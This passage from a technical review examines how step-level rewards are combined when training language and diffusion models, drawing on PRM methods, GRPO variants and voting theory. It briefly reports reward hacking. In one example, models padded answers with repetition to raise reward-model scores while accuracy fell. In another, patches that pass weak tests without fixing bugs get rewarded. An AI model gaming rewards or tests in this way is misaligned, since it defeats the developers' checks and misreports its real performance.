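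Under the theorem, step rewards of this kind do not change which policy is best under the outcome reward, even if the outcome reward is mistaken. If the outcome reward does not penalize skipping the eligibility check, these step rewards cannot make the best policy perform the check. A developer who wants the check has to include it in the outcome reward or accept step rewards that change the goal.

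### Letting the outcome come first

Another compromise is to let step scores decide only between attempts with the same outcome. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, do this when training agents to fix software. Test results alone give the same reward to a direct fix and to one that follows many pointless searches. So a model also gives each finished trajectory a process score, s, from 0 to 1, using criteria such as whether the agent edited the right function. For a constant γ between 0.5 and 1 (not a discount factor here), the reward is:

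- (1 − γ)s if the tests fail
- γ + (1 − γ)s if the tests pass

At γ = 0.7, failing attempts score from 0 to 0.3 and passing attempts from 0.7 to 1. Every pass outranks every failure, which makes the rule a serial dictatorship with the outcome first. But tests can be unreliable or incomplete, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. A patch that passes weak tests without fixing the bug outranks every failing attempt, even one that needed only a one-line change to fix it.

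If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's standardisation cancels the factor 1 − γ and turns tiny differences in process score into large advantages. For example, process scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 become advantages ranging from −1.34 to 1.34. By comparison, the advantages would be only about 1 and −1 in a group with two passes and two failures, if the two passes had the same process score and so did the two failures.

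Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by standardising only the outcomes and adding the process scores afterwards. Their method, PROGRS, gives each solution the advantage

A = A_outcome + λ·S

where λ sets the strength of the process score S. Correct solutions keep their full process score. For wrong ones, PROGRS first subtracts the average process score of all the wrong solutions in the group. In one example, a model assumes without justification that four variables are equal and gets a wrong answer through tidy reasoning. Its process score is 0.736, but the wrong solutions in its group average 0.643, so S is only 0.093.

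This *centring* matters most when every solution is wrong. The outcome advantages are then all zero, and uncentred process scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 would reinforce all four solutions. Centring changes the scores to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3, so training favours the better attempts over the worst one. Unlike SWE-TRACE, PROGRS does not guarantee that correct solutions come first, because it adds the process score to the outcome advantage. But the outcome advantage of a correct solution over a wrong one is never much below 2, so with process scores between 0 and 1, a wrong solution could overtake a correct one only if λ were about 2 or more.

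With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight solutions per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023. Outcome-only training with sixteen solutions per problem scored 69.7% and 52.0%. Without centring, PROGRS scored 67.8% on MATH-500, which was worse than using no process scores. The advantage was less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS led on three of six benchmarks, but scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 66.0% for an outcome-only baseline. The baselines had at least as many solutions per problem as PROGRS, but these comparisons do not fully account for the compute used to run the PRM.

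The process score in PROGRS conflicts with the argument from iterated expectations. PROGRS averages the step scores in groups of three and lowers the result if the scores vary. Forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 get a process score of 0.58, while three forecasts of 0.7 get 0.70. When forecasts are accurate, this penalises a solution for resolving doubts. Yet removing the penalty reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.9% to 71.8%. A plausible explanation is that sudden changes in a real PRM's scores are often errors rather than new information about the solution.

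### Tying the step scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define step scores so that they cannot conflict with the final one. Their method, *Conditional Reward Modeling* (CRM), estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the first fatal error, given that no earlier step did. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a solution is still free of fatal errors after step t is

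S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to log S(T), where T is the last step. For example, if h is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, then S falls from 0.90 to 0.72 and then to 0.68. The rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, which add up to log 0.68.

Since S(t) can never rise, its last value is also its minimum, and it equals the product of the conditional probabilities. The product, the minimum and the last score led to three different choices in the running example, but under CRM they are always equal. Before the last step, however, S(t) is not a forecast of success. It can be close to 1 early in a hard problem that the solver will probably fail, and it can never rise from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0.

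Zhang and colleagues justify the step rewards as potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. But this potential does not return to zero at the end, so the total shaping reward differs between solutions, and shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. If nothing else checks the answer, log S(T) is the whole objective, so CRM's last score alone determines a solution's total reward.

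That is risky if the language model can raise the score without reasoning better. In the experiments, two rival reward models gave rising rewards as training continued, while the answers filled with repetition and accuracy fell. CRM avoided this problem, probably in part because its step rewards are never positive, so padding cannot increase the total. Trained without answer checking, CRM scored 77.8% on MATH-500, against 76.0% for the best rival. It led 43.3% to 26.6% on the AIME 2024 competition, a difference of only five problems out of 30, and trailed 67.5% to 70.0% on AMC 2023.

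CRM also did well in *beam search*, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each stage and extends them. On MATH-500, with a 7-billion-parameter solver and 100 samples, it reached 64.1%, compared with 61.1% for the best other method. The gains in best-of-N were smaller, and some other methods did better in a few settings.

Step labels improved accuracy even when only the last score decided the winner. Without the part of CRM's training that locates the first error, accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.0% when choosing among 8 solutions and 38.2% when choosing among 128. With it, accuracy was 53.0% and 56.6%. Locating the first error in just 10% of the applicable training examples raised accuracy with 128 solutions to 47.6%.

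## How do diffusion models handle conflict between denoising steps?

All the images in a batch pass through the same noise levels, so a developer can compare them step by step without matching the steps first. But an image that scores higher than another at one step can score lower at the next. Savani and colleagues plotted the scores of two images for the same prompt, using PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The two curves cross repeatedly. One image's score dips at t = 0.86 and recovers, the other's drops sharply at t = 0.71, and both end at about 0.90.

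### Why two images change places

An image's layout settles while the image is still mostly noise, and its texture settles near the end, so one image can surpass another in texture only in the late steps. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image arranges the two animals better, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body, and the rejected image has better details.

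Mixed verdicts like this are common. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) applies automatic measures to Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between pairs of images. Nearly half of the preferred images had a lower aesthetic score than the rejected one, and about 40% matched the prompt less well. More than 70% were worse on at least one of the two measures, roughly as expected if the measures were unrelated. Some of these conflicts probably come from errors in the measures.

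Chance also changes the order of two images, because the remaining steps usually add fresh random noise and one half-finished image can lead to many finished ones. Ren and colleagues define the score of a noisy image x_t as the average reward of the finished images it can lead to, E[r(x₀) | x_t]. A single finished image is one draw from that distribution and may be unusually good or bad. Their examples include pairs whose order at an intermediate step conflicts with the final order, but they do not count how often this happens.

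Calculating this average would require finishing each image many times, so most methods score one predicted clean image instead. A flow-matching model predicts the direction v from the clean image to the noise, so the predicted clean image is x̂₀ = x_t − t·v. This prediction is an average of the possible finished images and may not resemble any of them. If a cat could still end up on the left or the right, the prediction may show a faint blur on each side.

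Ren and colleagues measured the resulting error by finishing each noisy image 100 times. With 12 of 20 steps left, the average error was 5.5% for an aesthetic score and 22.6% for a measure of how well the image file compresses. With one step left, both errors were below 1%. They argue that such errors have little effect because training needs only the order of two images, but they did not measure how often the errors changed that order.

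Extra denoising passes give a clearer image to score. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DenseGRPO* while training a model on intermediate scores. With a single pass before scoring, the model did worse than one trained only on final scores. Running all the remaining steps worked best but increased the compute for 20 training steps from 11 to 19 GPU hours.

### Copying the final order to every step

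Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, two early adaptations of DPO, let the finished images decide. Suppose trajectory w ends in the preferred image and trajectory l in the rejected one. Both methods then apply this loss at each step t:

−log σ( β·log [p(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t) / p_ref(x^w_{t−1} | x^w_t)] − β·log [p(x^l_{t−1} | x^l_t) / p_ref(x^l_{t−1} | x^l_t)] )

Here p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference copy, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference. Flow-GRPO similarly gives every step of a trajectory the same number, the GRPO advantage of the finished image.

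The last evaluation alone then determines the preference between whole trajectories, which social choice theory calls a dictatorship. This rules out cyclic preferences but can give steps credit they don't deserve. Savani and colleagues point out that if an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later one corrects it, a high final score reinforces both steps.

Ren and colleagues identify a second problem, in the direction of the update. Each denoising step draws x_{t−1} from a normal distribution around a predicted mean μ(x_t). If the model responds to training in a similar way at both noisy images, the loss pushes its prediction in the direction

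(x^w_{t−1} − x^l_{t−1}) + (μ(x^l_t) − μ(x^w_t))

The second part points towards the rejected image. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the preferred trajectory has a mean of 5 and a sample of 5.1, and the rejected one has a mean of 2 and a sample of 2.4. The first part is then 2.7 and the second is −3. The update therefore moves the prediction away from the preferred image, by an amount proportional to −0.3.

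Both problems matter less when we average over many examples. A mistake that later steps always correct is equally common in winning and losing trajectories, so its rewards and penalties cancel. More generally, if the model generates its own pairs and still equals its reference copy, the average update raises the chance of producing a winning image. Copying the final order then makes training noisier, but the average update is still in the right direction. This argument does not apply to Diffusion-DPO, which learns from a fixed set of images made by other models.

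Copying can work well. The GenEval benchmark checks whether an image has the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. Deng and colleagues list a GenEval score of 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 0.95 after Flow-GRPO training on that benchmark's reward. Later methods therefore have little room to improve on this measure, though they may reach that score faster.

### Comparing continuations of one noisy image

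*Step-by-step preference optimization* (SPO), from Liang and colleagues, compares images at each denoising step rather than whole trajectories. It draws four possible next images from one noisy image, and a preference model trained on noisy images picks the best and the worst. SPO applies the DPO loss to this pair, then continues from one of the four, chosen at random. *TailorPO*, from Ren and colleagues, draws two possible next images, ranks them by the scores of their predicted clean images, and continues from the higher-scoring one.

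Both continuations start from the same x_t, so they have the same mean, and the misleading second part of the update disappears. The remaining part, x^w_{t−1} − x^l_{t−1}, points from the rejected sample to the preferred one. Each step also compares only its own candidates, so majority preferences across steps cannot form a cycle.

Choosing the higher-scoring continuation at each denoising step does not always produce the best image, even when the scores are accurate. Suppose continuation X always leads to a finished image worth 0.80, while Y leads to 0.95 or 0.45 with equal probability. Their expected rewards are 0.80 and 0.70, so X is chosen. But if the next step again offers two continuations and keeps the better one, Y reaches 0.95 three times out of four and averages 0.825. The local score for Y is too low because it does not account for the later selection.

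The two papers differ on which sample to continue from. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by continuing from the winner, its aesthetic score fell from 5.37 to 3.96. Continuing from the loser gave 5.34, and a random choice gave 5.89. They explain that always following one kind of sample keeps the model from learning on varied trajectories. TailorPO continues from the winner, yet it raised the same model's aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.66 on prompts about animals. It chooses between two continuations, while SPO chooses among four, and it trains at only five of the 20 steps, so its selection may not reduce variety enough to lower the score.

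Ren and colleagues also tested the parts of TailorPO separately. Ranking the images at each step, without a shared starting point, gave an aesthetic score of 6.40. Adding the shared starting point raised the score to 6.69. D3PO, which copies the final ranking to every step, scored 6.46 in their main comparison. The shared starting point therefore appears to have contributed more than ranking at each step, though these scores come from runs with different random seeds.

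Continuations of one image share most of their layout, so these comparisons mainly teach detail. SPO also skips the noisiest quarter of the process, where layout forms. When Liang and colleagues included that quarter, the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 5.11. On the larger model SDXL, SPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics (6.36 against 6.02) but lower on GenEval (55.2 against 59.6). People chose SPO's images over Diffusion-DPO's for visual appeal in 58% of comparisons.

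For SDXL, the continuations were so similar after one step that the preference model had trouble telling them apart, so Liang and colleagues ran each continuation for four steps before comparing them. This is a compromise between the two approaches, because running every continuation to the end would amount to ranking finished images again.

### Can a better scorer use the noisiest steps?

*Latent preference optimization* (LPO), the method in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model*, also compares continuations of one image, but its scorer is built from a diffusion model. The scorer takes the noisy image as input, rather than a predicted clean version. With this scorer, the noisiest steps were the most useful.

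| Steps used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.47 | 42.6 |
| 0–200, least noise | 5.43 | 40.1 |
| 250–450 | 5.53 | 43.0 |
| 500–700 | 5.74 | 44.4 |
| 750–950, most noise | 5.85 | 48.3 |
| All | 5.95 | 48.4 |

Training on the noisiest steps alone gave almost the full improvement on GenEval, so those steps probably hurt SPO because of its scorer. A developer should not give early steps a low weight just because an existing scorer evaluates them inaccurately. On SDXL, LPO scored 59.3 on GenEval and Diffusion-DPO scored 57.8, so comparing continuations can improve layout too.

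SPO and LPO train their scorers by adding noise to two finished images and assuming that the human preference between them still holds, even though both methods were meant to avoid this assumption. If people preferred an image for its fine detail, heavy noise hides that detail and the label may be wrong.

LPO reduces this risk by filtering the training pairs. The strictest filter requires the preferred image to be at least as good as the other image on an aesthetic score and on two measures of how well it matches the prompt. This unanimity rule keeps only 101,573 of 511,840 pairs. Looser versions allow the preferred image to have a somewhat lower aesthetic score.

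| Largest aesthetic deficit allowed | Pairs kept | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 |
| 1 | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 |
| No filter | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 |

The researchers chose the second filter because it had the best PickScore, 21.69. Discarding two thirds of the data improved both measures compared with no filter. But the threshold also determines how much beauty the trained model gives up for accuracy, so choosing a threshold implicitly sets the weights, much as standardisation does.

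### Rewarding each step for its gain

Instead of copying the final reward to every step, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, from Savani and colleagues, and DenseGRPO reward each step by its gain in score, g_t = R_{t−1} − R_t, where t counts down towards the finished image. A step that damages the image gets a negative gain even if later steps repair the damage. If the scores predicted the final reward exactly, each gain would equal the step's effect on the expected final reward. A step whose benefit appears only in later scores gets too little credit. Savani and colleagues tried giving each step a share of later gains, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and saw no significant improvement.

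An image's gains add up to its final score minus its initial score, so ranking by total gain is the same as ranking by final score only if all the candidates start with the same score. Savani and colleagues ensure this by starting all the candidates from the same noise. Deng and colleagues' algorithm for setting noise levels draws separate initial noise for each image. If training groups do the same, an image that rises from 0.40 to 0.75 has a larger gain than one that rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though its final score is lower. Ranking by gain may be reasonable in training, since the model does not control its initial noise, but it would be a poor way to select a finished image.

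Gains also depend on how much randomness the developer adds. A flow-matching model normally produces the same image from the same starting noise, so these methods add noise at every step to produce different candidates. Deng and colleagues found that with a standard setting, nearly all the gains at one late step were negative, because the extra noise did more damage than the step could repair. They therefore adjust the noise separately at each step, raising it while positive and negative gains are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

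In experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DenseGRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval against 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, and 0.95 against 0.92 for accuracy in rendering text. After training on PickScore, the results were 24.64 and 23.31. DenseGRPO did worse than Flow-GRPO in all three tasks on DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, which suggests that some of the improvement is specific to the reward it trained on.

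The main benefit of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO is faster training. Each iteration takes longer, but Savani and colleagues report that the method converges 20–40% faster overall. After training on PickScore, it scored 0.71 on GenEval, against 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Both scored 0.60 without *classifier-free guidance*, a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. Savani and colleagues also report a score of 0.87 after 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval itself and compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. That comparison is doubtful, because Deng and colleagues list 0.95 for Flow-GRPO with the same base model.

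### When standardised gains become votes

The two methods standardise gains differently. Savani and colleagues use one mean and one standard deviation for all the steps and candidates in a group. Deng and colleagues use separate ones for each step:

- Joint: (g_t − mean of all gains) / standard deviation of all gains
- Per step: (g_t − mean of gains at step t) / standard deviation of gains at step t

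Gains are largest in the early steps, and joint standardisation preserves this difference between steps. Per-step standardisation gives every step the same spread, which magnifies small and possibly random differences near the end. When Savani and colleagues compared the two, the model learned faster with joint standardisation, but both methods reached similar final rewards.

With two candidates, per-step standardisation turns the gains into votes, for the same reason as in GDPO with two candidates, though neither paper makes this calculation. Each of the two gains lies exactly one standard deviation from their mean, so the larger becomes +1 and the smaller −1, however far apart they are. (Software that divides by n − 1 gives ±0.71 instead, which scales the totals but doesn't change the winner.) A candidate's total over all steps is therefore the number of steps it won minus the number it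 lost, and the candidate with the positive total has won a majority vote.

Candidates A and C from the running example show that this vote can contradict the final score. If both start at 0.50, their standardised gains are:

| | Early | Middle | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gain | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C, gain | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, per step | 1 | −1 | 1 | **1** |
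| C, per step | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A, joint | 1.10 | −1.87 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| C, joint | −0.71 | 0.60 | 0.27 | **0.16** |

C ends with a higher score than A, 0.90 against 0.80, and joint standardisation ranks C first. Per-step standardisation ranks A first because A gained more at two of the three steps, and its large loss in the middle counts for no more than its small lead at the end.

The cycles seen in majority voting can also occur here. Suppose three candidates start with equal scores, and over three steps X gains 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, Y gains 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and Z gains 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each gains 0.6 in total, so their finished images have equal scores. But in groups of two, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two steps to one. In a single group of three, they tie.

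Training never explicitly calculates these totals, which describe the net preference over whole trajectories. The update reinforces A's early and late steps and C's middle step, and a model might learn to combine them. Combining them is sensible if each gain measures the effect of its own step, but less so if two of the three wins are noise.

Larger groups retain more information about the size of a gain, but only up to a point, because no standardised gain in a group of N candidates can exceed √(N − 1). This limit is 1 for a pair and about 4.8 for the groups of 24 in DenseGRPO, so one exceptional step in those groups can outweigh several ordinary ones. The result still depends on the other candidates at each step, as it does whenever a method standardises gains before adding them.

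Joint standardisation can give even the worst early step in a group a positive advantage, because early gains tend to be large and may all exceed the overall mean. Subtracting each step's mean but dividing by one common standard deviation would fix this problem and still rank candidates by their total gain. Savani and colleagues tried a similar method, subtracting a running average of past gains at each step, and found no significant improvement.

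### Combining scores while the images form

A developer can also use intermediate scores without training, by dropping weak candidates early and copying strong ones. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version *Feynman–Kac steering*. The program generates several images at once. At a few chosen steps, it gives each image a positive weight, called a *potential*, and draws a new set from the current images with probabilities proportional to those weights. Random noise in later steps makes identical copies diverge.

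They compare three potentials, where r is the score of the predicted clean image and λ controls how strongly scores affect the draw:

- Difference: exp(λ × the change in r since the last draw)
- Maximum: exp(λ × the highest r so far)
- Sum: exp(λ × the sum of every r so far)

Suppose A, B and C start with equal scores and the program draws only at the late point, with λ = 10. The chance of drawing each candidate is then:

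| Potential | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 26% | 4% | **71%** |
| Maximum | **45%** | 27% | 27% |
| Sum | **59%** | 36% | 5% |

With a single draw, the difference potential depends only on the latest score, so C is the most likely choice. The other two potentials favour A because of its early score of 0.95.

These preferences are temporary because Singhal and colleagues require the potentials along any complete trajectory to multiply to exp(λ·r(x₀)), where r(x₀) is the reward of the finished image. The difference potential does this automatically. For the other two, the last potential is exp(λ·r(x₀)) divided by the product of all the earlier ones, which cancels any advantage an image got along the way. All three rules would therefore produce finished images in the same proportions with unlimited candidates, but they can differ with only a few, because an image that the program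 drops early cannot return.

The experiments fit this account. Singhal and colleagues steered four Stable Diffusion models using ImageReward, another model of human preferences. With four candidates, the maximum had the highest average GenEval score on every model, beating the difference by a mean of 2.4 points. With eight candidates, it still led on every model, but its mean lead shrank to 1.0 point. The sum scored lowest on three of the four models with four candidates and on all four with eight.

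The difference potential may do worse because ImageReward has an upper limit. An image whose score reaches the limit early cannot improve, so it gets a lower weight than a mediocre image whose score is still rising. The maximum potential avoids this problem, but it produced less varied images.

Most of the benefit came from choosing the best final image. Best-of-N with four images raised GenEval scores by 7.6 to 10.7 points over a single image. Steering with the maximum potential before keeping the best of the four added another 0.3 to 2.2 points.

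A better scorer can also matter more than the choice of rule. In a test where the model generated images from a given class, such as a kind of animal, the average probability of the correct class was 0.59 with the difference potential and 0.65 with the maximum. With a scorer trained on noisy images, both potentials reached 0.88.

### When the steps vote on an answer

Some language models also work by diffusion. They start with a sequence of masked words, predict all of them at once, keep the most confident predictions, and mask the rest to predict again. Every step therefore produces a complete draft. If the task is a math problem, each draft contains an answer that a program can compare with the answers in other drafts. The candidates here are the different answers within one trajectory, and each step's draft counts as a vote for the answer it contains.

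*Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion language models often reach a correct answer and then replace it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, LLaDA-8B-Instruct's final answer was correct 68.5% of the time, but the correct answer appeared at some step for 80.5% of problems. A selection rule could not recover all of this difference, because a model that keeps changing its answer has more chances to be right by accident, and the rule must choose without access to the correct answer.

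Their rule picks the answer a with the highest weighted vote:

a* = the answer that maximises Σ_t f(t) × [1 if the draft at step t gives a, otherwise 0]

The weight f(t) can be constant, or it can grow linearly or exponentially towards the end. Suppose a model takes 64 steps, gives the answer 25 at steps 30 to 55 and the answer 2 at the last nine, and holds no earlier answer for long. With equal weights, this is an ordinary vote, and 25 wins by 26 votes to 9. If each step's weight equals its number, 25 still wins, by 1,105 to 540. If the weight doubles at every step, 2 wins because the last nine steps outweigh all the others combined.

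Voting improved accuracy by an average of 1.5% over the model's final answers, with almost no extra computation because the drafts already exist. This gain is small compared with the 12-point difference on GSM8K. One likely reason is that the drafts are far from independent. Each keeps words from the one before, so a long run of identical answers may reflect a single early guess.

Wang and colleagues also used the disagreement between steps as a training signal. They grouped drafts with the same meaning and used entropy to measure how widely the answers were spread across the groups, with zero meaning that every draft agreed. Entropy tended to be lower for questions the model answered correctly. Training with GRPO to reduce entropy, without using correct answers, raised accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, by an average of 24.7%. Adding a reward for correct answers raised that gain only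 slightly, to 25.3%, and gave gains of 2.0% on GSM8K and 4.3% on the MATH500 competition problems. The entropy reward alone is the same for a model that settles on the right answer and one that settles equally early on a wrong one.

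## Who can manipulate the result, and which rules limit this?

People who supply scores can misreport them, a model in training can adapt its trajectories to the rule, and a developer can change the winner by choosing which points along the trajectories to score. The comparisons so far left this out by treating scores and trajectories as fixed. Social choice theory has mostly studied voters who misreport, and its central result is that under almost every rule, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting.

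### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no rule is strategyproof if it also has these four properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- It accepts every possible profile of rankings.
- It always picks exactly one winner.
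- At least three candidates can win.
- It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose favourite among those candidates always wins.

For example, under the Borda count, B beat A by 14 marks to 13 in the earlier profile of seven evaluation points that included the near-copy B′. Three of the points ranked the candidates A, B, B′, C. If one of them instead reports A, B′, C, B, then B loses two marks and A wins 13 to 12.

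Collecting scores instead of rankings does not prevent manipulation, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure. If participants can have any preferences, then one of them dictates the outcome, only two outcomes are possible, or somebody's best report sometimes depends on what the others report.

Choosing the winner partly by chance helps only a little. As *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains, Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof randomised rule is a lottery over rules that either use only one voter's ranking or allow only two candidates to win. If the rule must also never pick a candidate that every voter ranks below the same other candidate, only *random dictatorship* remains, which draws a voter at random and picks that voter's favourite. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reaches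 the same conclusion for rules that can return a set of winners.

On the seven-point profile without B′, a random dictatorship that treats all points alike picks A with probability 3/7, and B and C with probability 2/7 each. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) describes a family of strategyproof rules that includes a randomised Borda count, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to its Borda score. This gives A 38%, B 33% and C 29%, barely better than ignoring the rankings and giving each candidate a one-third chance. Maximal lotteries use the profile better, but they are not random dictatorships, so they must be open to manipulation.

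### Does the median stop exaggeration?

A trained PRM has no stake in the result and does not adjust its scores in response to those from other evaluation points. The theorem matters when people with a stake in the result supply the scores or the reward models that produce them.

Suppose a company's accuracy, safety and cost teams score two candidates, X and Y. X gets 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 from the three teams, in that order, and Y gets 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. X wins by 0.60 to 0.55 on both the mean and the median. The cost team prefers Y, so it reports 0 for X and 1 for Y instead. Y now wins on the mean, by 0.68 to 0.43, but X still wins on the median. The medians don't change because the cost team's honest scores were already below the median for X and above it for Y.

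The median does not always give this protection. If the honest scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for X and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for Y, X wins with a median of 0.6 to Y's 0.5. The cost team can make Y win by reporting 0 for X, which lowers X's median to 0.4.

With an odd number of evaluators, nobody who prefers the losing candidate can both lower the winner's median and raise the loser's. Suppose candidate X has a higher median than candidate Y. The cost team can lower X's median only if its honest score for X is at or above that median, and it can raise Y's median only if its honest score for Y is at or below Y's median. A team that met both conditions would score X above Y, so it would have no reason to help Y. Under the mean, a team can do both unless its honest scores are already extreme.

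The median is fully strategyproof for the narrower task of choosing a point on a line when every voter's preferences are single-peaked. A voter whose favourite point is below the median can move the median only by reporting a value above it, which makes the result worse for that voter. Hervé Moulin characterised all such rules in 1980. Elkind and colleagues describe how these *generalized median rules* take the n favourite points that voters report, add n − 1 fixed values, and return the median of them all. With favourites of 2, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, fixed values of 0 and 10 give the ordinary median, 5. Fixed values of 0 and 0 give the minimum, 2, and fixed values of 4 and 4 give 4. Under these rules, no group of voters can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. But the order of the options along the line must be fixed in advance, or a false report could change it.

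Moulin's result protects a candidate's score from manipulation if each evaluating team wants that score to be close to its own honest estimate. A team that wants candidate X to lose will report 0 under almost any rule. The median limits how far one such team can lower X's score, but two teams out of three can set it to 0.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that medians can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three judges estimate the probabilities that a solution's first error is in the first half, in the second half, or nowhere. Their estimates are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The median for each possibility is 0.3, so the three medians add up to 0.9 rather than 1. The means do add up to 1, but any judge can shift them by exaggerating.

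### Strategic feedback in reward learning

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who compare pairs of trajectories and want the trained model to suit their own preferences. It proves that under one existing method, a single strategic labeler can reduce the average benefit to labelers from nearly its maximum to almost zero. In the paper's example, the labeler does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

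Requiring honesty to be every labeler's best strategy also lowers the benefit a method can guarantee. With k labelers, any such "strategyproof" method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or 10% with ten labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one labeler, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed outcomes, which may both be nearly worthless.

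The proposed method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median across labelers for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. If the data cover the possible policies well, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. But the guarantee assumes that training can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for agents because a more thorough search usually takes more steps.

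*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids exaggeration by counting only votes. For each choice between two outputs, a person's report counts as a vote for one of them, however strongly they prefer it. The paper proves that this is strategyproof when each person's benefit is a weighted sum of features and adds up over the choices. In the example with three teams, X would win by two votes to one whatever numbers the cost team reported. But two evaluators with leads of 0.01 can outvote one with a lead of 0.90. A full description of strategyproof mechanisms for people who maximise expected benefit remains an open problem.

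A developer who collects feedback repeatedly can also reward honest feedback over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) designs a mechanism that does this for crowd workers who might misreport to gain influence or payment. The mechanism suits paid annotators better than company teams that care about the final model.

### What does a policy learn from summed step scores?

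The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters may not manipulate an election even when they could, because they would need to know how others will vote and because the best false ranking can be computationally hard to find. These obstacles give little protection against a *policy* (the model in training), because training tries many outputs and reinforces whatever scores well.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the aggregation rule matters. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The paper's method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. It credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst reward, and later steps with zero.

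Suppose a model writes two steps of general thinking with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, then two flawed solution steps with rewards of −0.4 and −0.2. Without discounting, the sums from each step onwards are 0.9, 0.1, −0.6 and −0.2, so training reinforces the thinking and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Using the minimum instead gives −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0, so training reinforces nothing in the failed solution.

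PURE approximates the minimum by giving low rewards more weight before adding them:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the four steps in the example receive credits of −0.38, −0.38, −0.38 and −0.02. In a blog post about the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they did not use the product because it cannot handle negative rewards, since two bad steps would multiply to a positive number, and because it approaches zero when there are many steps.

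The researchers trained a PRM on human labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In a mixed version, a tenth of the problems also had a *verifiable reward*, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, summation made training collapse at step 25, even with the verifiable rewards. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps.

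The table gives the average score of the best saved version of each model, using the minimum for process rewards.

| Model | Before training | Process rewards only | Verifiable rewards only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | **47.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | **53.3** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | **43.3** |

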